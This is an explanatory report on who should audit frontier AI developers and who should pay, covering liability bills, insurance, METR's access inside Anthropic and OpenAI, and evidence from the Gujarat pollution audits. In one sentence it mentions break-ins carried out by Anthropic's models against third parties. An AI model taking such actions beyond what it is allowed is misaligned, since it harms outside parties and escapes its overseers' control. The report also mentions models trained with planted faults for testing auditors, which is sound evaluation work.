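*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a limited safe harbor, which would legally protect auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established best practices. Without it, an auditor might avoid the riskiest clients or write a report so full of qualifications that nobody can use it. But if the protection also covered careless work, people who relied on a bad audit would have nobody to sue. Protecting auditors from claims over authorized testing, but not over careless conclusions, would avoid much of this problem.

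Other proposals would protect the developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls liability a "stick" and immunity a "carrot" that lawmakers could offer in return for outside audits and disclosure. The argument for immunity is that companies would disclose more of their faults if claimants couldn't use the disclosures against them.

The RISE Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would apply this idea to AI products used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that developers would have to publish their evaluation methods, performance figures and known failure modes, and update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new flaw. A developer that missed the deadline or acted recklessly would lose the protection. Professionals would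 remain liable to their clients, so a doctor would have to read the documentation carefully.

As filed, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. These harms include death or serious injury to at least 100 people, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that was merely careless could therefore keep its protection after a disaster. An audit that had warned of the danger would be important evidence of recklessness, which would give developers a reason not to commission one.

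A weaker form of protection would let a company present a good audit as evidence of care and let the claimant challenge it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, proposes something similar in a model bill that would make rigorous testing before release one factor in deciding whether an AI model is defective. This seems a better balance than immunity for publishing documents, which may be of poor quality, because the company would get some credit for testing and the injured person could still win.

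Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability after the fact is inadequate for the most advanced AI and "in certain respects perverse". Society relies on developers to discover the risks of their own models, but what they find can later count against them. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance.

Several bills in Congress would make it easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a business using a model could be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The home insurer would then need good records of the model as well as its own chatbot. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third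 parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, released a discussion draft on December 2, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could cover events like the break-ins by Anthropic's models. If liability did not depend on fault, records of careful testing would no longer be a defense, but logs would still help to establish what the model did and whether it caused the loss. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger rules.

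### How insurers use audits

An underwriter can use an audit to decide whether to insure a company's AI system and how much to charge. For Model B, the assessor estimated an error rate of 2%, with an interval of 1.0% to 4.9%. If the model answered 100,000 questions a year and the home insurer had to compensate customers $75 for each wrong answer, the expected annual cost would be $150,000, but it could plausibly be anywhere from $75,000 to about $368,000. A cautious underwriter would charge for some of that uncertainty, so a larger test could pay for itself through a lower premium.

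Whether some insurance policies pay out also depends on a test result. In 2025, Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London against losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. It assesses the system at the start. If a chatbot's accuracy later fell from 95% to 85%, the policy could pay out. With 400 fresh questions in each test, a 10-point fall would be well outside the margin of error of about 4 points, but a 3-point fall might be due to chance. The two sides should agree in advance on the questions, the grader and the size of fall that counts.

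A company can lose its insurance coverage if it makes a false statement in its application. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber insurance policy because the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The customer agreed to the cancellation. A company would run the same risk if it told its underwriter that staff reviewed every chatbot answer, but its logs showed that staff reviewed only some.

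Ordinary business insurance may not cover AI errors. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions and to require explicit coverage of AI risks when buying from leading developers.

Insurers also worry that many clients could have losses at once. A warehouse fire rarely spreads to another city, but a fault in a popular model could affect thousands of businesses on the same day. An audit of one business's chatbot can't measure that risk. To estimate it, an underwriter needs to know how many of its clients use the same model snapshot.

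## Who is qualified to audit AI, and who should pay?

The developer usually chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides which records the auditor may read. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Auditors who see only a few selected documents may also miss problems and judge the developer too leniently without realizing it.

A developer can also hire several audit firms and publish only the best report. Suppose each firm has a 30% chance of missing or excusing a serious fault in a system. With three firms, the chance of at least one clean report is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, even if every firm does honest work. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for standard terms of engagement that prevent this. It also calls for auditors to disclose financial relationships, and for a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

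### The White House accord

The six companies that signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026 made few commitments about who would check them. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

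The accord asks each company to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether its controls work. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could comply by letting a hostile expert examine everything, but it could also comply by hiring a firm that helped design its controls and limiting what that firm examines. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before the work starts, and independent checks on the quality of audits.

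Rules like these would also bring customers to Desai's firm, Schellman, and keep out some of its competitors, which is a reason to ask for evidence that accreditation makes audits more truthful. The criticism shouldn't be dismissed on those grounds, since anyone can read the accord and look for the missing definitions.

The accord's best protection may be a committee of independent board members, which is supposed to oversee the findings and the company's response. US law requires a similar committee at listed companies to hire and pay the financial auditor, so that the managers being audited don't do it.

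### Who has the skills?

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a column first published in the Chicago Tribune, argues that the Illinois law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. That is mostly true, since no state licenses AI auditors and very few people have investigated a leading developer from the inside. But the first Illinois audits aren't due until 2028, and the necessary skills exist, though seldom in the same person.

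Desai thinks an audit needs both accounting and machine-learning expertise, and that neither qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Accountants know how to test whether a control worked all year and how to tell clients things they don't want to hear, while machine-learning researchers know why a model that passed a test might still fail in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that firms form consortia or subcontract the parts of an audit they can't do.

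A joint offering from the accountants' institute AICPA and the insurance company AIUC is an early attempt at this. It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on how a company protects its customers' data, with AIUC-1 certification, which includes technical tests of AI agents. For the home insurer, the accountant could confirm that only authorized staff can change the policy database, and the testers could try to make the chatbot promise cover that doesn't exist. The testers repeat their work every quarter, which is not often enough to replace the insurer's own monitoring.

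Accreditation could help buyers find competent auditors, if it tests what candidates can do rather than which courses they have taken. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several tiers of certification, with endorsements for specialties. An accrediting body could base part of the exam on models with planted faults, like the 56 that Sheshadri and colleagues trained. It would need to give each team about 40 models to distinguish reliably between a team that finds 60% of such faults and one that finds 30%. The faults would have to be new and secret, because a team could look up published ones.

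An exam can't show whether a team will report what it finds when the client objects. To check this, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government and the power to withdraw accreditation. The proposal is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron. Its inspectors review a selection of financial audits each year. They found too little evidence to support the auditor's opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, even licensed accountants working to detailed standards needed this checking, and AI auditors don't have such standards yet.

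### Assessors inside the developers

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave outside assessors much closer access than a normal evaluation allows.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15, 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| Who gets access | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | About what an employee can | Whatever falls within an agreed scope |
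| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report | The assessors publish independently |
| What the developer can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's arrangement is better for finding problems that nobody thought to look for, because METR's staff don't need a new agreement each time they follow a lead. OpenAI's arrangement brings in more kinds of expertise, and the four organizations can catch each other's mistakes where their scopes overlap. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. METR now works inside both companies, which helps it compare them but also means it needs the goodwill of both.

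Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners. But bank examiners work for the government and can demand records by law, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to it. Even legal power may not be enough if supervisors don't use it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had not pushed hard enough to get the problems fixed.

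METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of a right to publish. Anthropic did not stop METR from reporting that the company's progress had accelerated and that its August risk report had understated this. But it redacted most of METR's best evidence, arguing that publication could help other developers speed up.

That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company makes its research faster would be useful to competitors. But a company could also give that reason to hide embarrassing evidence, and a reader can't tell which it was from the redacted report. Even a short redaction can remove the main support for a conclusion. METR did disclose how important the missing evidence was, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

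One remedy is to let a regulator or a second auditor read the full report and state publicly whether the evidence supports it. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but it would no longer depend on one organization's word. The November assessment is only an early test of the new arrangement, because METR began the work two months before Anthropic announced the arrangement.

### New York City's hiring audits

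New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. An employer covered by Local Law 144 must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, publish a summary and tell applicants that it uses the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for one group / selection rate for the most selected group

If the software passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but the city's law doesn't require an employer with a low ratio to stop using the software.

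For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because each employer largely decides for itself whether its software is covered, and outsiders can't see how it decided. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have stopped using it or decided that the law didn't apply to them.

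For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law did not define independence clearly enough to settle the question.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

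None of these studies measured whether the law made hiring fairer, which would require a comparison with similar employers that it didn't cover. They do show that a legal duty to be audited can produce very few visible audits. This risk is smaller for the largest AI developers, because they are few and well known. It is serious for a law covering every business with a chatbot, because each business could decide privately that its chatbot didn't count. In both cases it would be unclear who counts as an independent auditor, and the White House accord doesn't settle this either.

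### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The auditors needed official certification and could audit the same plant for only a limited number of years in a row, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

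Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system for two years and left the other 240 on the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

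Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did, and many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the heaviest polluters.

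Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. A difference in skill can't explain that, since they were the same people with the same certificates. This is a problem for proposals that rely on accreditation alone.

The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. The results apply better to some AI audits than to others. A refusal rate or a hallucination rate is quite like a pollution reading, and cheaper to check, because a second team can rerun the test on the same snapshot of the model. A judgment about whether a safety committee took a warning seriously can't be compared with a legal limit, and a second team might honestly disagree with it.

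Random assignment also works best with a large pool of interchangeable auditors. Only a few organizations can audit a leading developer today, and some of them have worked for the developer they would audit. A regulator could still choose from the others and pay them centrally, which would stop the developer from rewarding a lenient auditor. The plants also had reason to fear a bad report because the state could punish them, while a developer has much less to fear under the White House accord.

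### Ways of paying

Suppose that an auditor has found a serious fault and cares only about money. Reporting it is worthwhile if

*d* × *P* > *q* × *G*

Here *d* is the chance that someone exposes a false report, *P* is the amount the auditor would lose if exposed, *q* is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing the client, and *G* is the future profit from that client. If *G* is $1 million and *q* is 40%, an honest report costs the auditor an expected $400,000 in future profit. With a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $8 million to outweigh that loss. If a second team reliably rechecked one report in four, the threshold would fall to $1.6 million. If someone other than the developer chose the auditor, *q* would be close to zero and a small penalty would be enough.

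Most auditors also care about their reputations and about doing the job properly, so the formula overstates the temptation. But evidence from the bond-rating industry suggests that the source of the fee matters. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's when only Moody's charged the companies. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the gap closed. The study wasn't an experiment, but its findings are hard to explain without the change in who paid.

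**Payment by the developer** is quick to arrange and needs no new law. Having the client pay also works well when the client wants the truth for its own use. The home insurer that pays an assessor to compare two models has no reason to want a flattering report, because it will bear the cost of a bad recommendation. A conflict of interest arises when the insurer shows the same report to a regulator.

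Under **a pooled fund**, every developer pays a levy and a separate body chooses the auditors, so the fee doesn't depend on the result. Deciding who runs the fund is harder than raising the money. Two audits a year for each of the accord's six signatories, at $1 million per audit, would cost $12 million a year, but developers that controlled the fund's board could still favor lenient auditors. A developer would also lose the ability to pick an auditor that knows its systems well.

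**Insurers** have a good reason to want accurate audits, because they pay when things go wrong. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the organization that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment. A similar arrangement would suit the home insurer's chatbot, whose errors are frequent and cheap, better than it would suit catastrophic risks. An insurer with a policy limit of $50 million would pay only 5% of the cost of a $1 billion disaster and would have little financial interest in the other 95%. An insurer that also sells certificates may want to approve customers so that it can sell them policies.

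**The state** can pay auditors who don't need developers' business and give them legal powers, but it has trouble hiring them. A June 2026 draft bill in the House would have let a federal AI center pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000, still less than OpenAI's top pay for a data scientist on its safety team. Government auditors may also face political pressure, especially when the government wants a developer to move quickly.

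Donations can also fund audits. As of 2025, METR did not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it did accept free model access and computing credits. This arrangement removes the fee, but the auditor still depends on developers for access, and donors have interests of their own.

For audits of the most advanced developers, a pooled fund with an independent body choosing the auditors seems best, because it is closest to what worked in Gujarat. The fund should also pay for a second team to repeat some of the tests. For an ordinary business testing its own chatbot, this arrangement would add a lot of administration for little benefit.

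### Proposals in Congress

The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" twice a year. To get a license, an organization would have had to show its independence from the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. It would have sent the government reports directly, and these would have described any material limits on its access. If it learned that an earlier finding no longer held, it would have had seven days to report this.

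The draft would also have let the government order another audit to reproduce a finding, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. A verifier could have lost its license if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk. This would have given verifiers a reason to be strict, but possibly also to avoid the riskiest clients. The center running the system would have received $100 million a year for three years to fund this and other work, and could have charged fees to verifiers and large developers.

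In July, the sponsors turned part of this draft into a separate bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23. As introduced, it set separate rules for large and very large developers and measured the thresholds for both over the previous three years.

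| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside review | Yearly audit | Yearly audit and ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |
| Main question | Does the developer follow its own safety plan? | Is the plan good enough? |

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This question is more important than the yearly audit's, because a developer with a weak safety plan could pass the audit by following the plan exactly, but it is also much harder to answer. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected loss is $1 million a year, which the benefits of almost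 any commercial model would exceed. The answer might be different if the disaster could kill a million people, but no audit can measure either probability with much precision.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets fairly loose qualifications for the yearly auditor, who must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Its financial rules are stricter. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so the ban on financial interests would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic while Anthropic kept its stake, but not from auditing Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

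A licensed verifier could subcontract specialized work but would remain fully responsible for it. PolicyRisk notes that a verifier could lose its license for a material misrepresentation or a loss of independence. A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent.

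The bill would also require a developer that redacts a published report to send the full version to a new Commerce Department official. For a report like METR's November assessment, someone outside the company could then check whether the redacted evidence supported the conclusion.

Both House texts let the developer choose its verifier and make the developer pay for it. A license can exclude incompetent firms and firms with obvious conflicts of interest, but Gujarat certified its auditors too, and they still reported what their clients wanted. A New York State Senate bill has the same weakness, because it defines a verifier as someone the developer engages and excludes only the developer's affiliates.

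The July bill would have replaced state audit rules, including those in Illinois. Trahan has since revised it, and Hashim and colleagues reported in December that neither it nor the two other major federal proposals would override stronger state laws. One of the other two, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers would no longer choose their evaluators. None of the three is law, so for now a developer that signed the White House accord can choose its own auditor.
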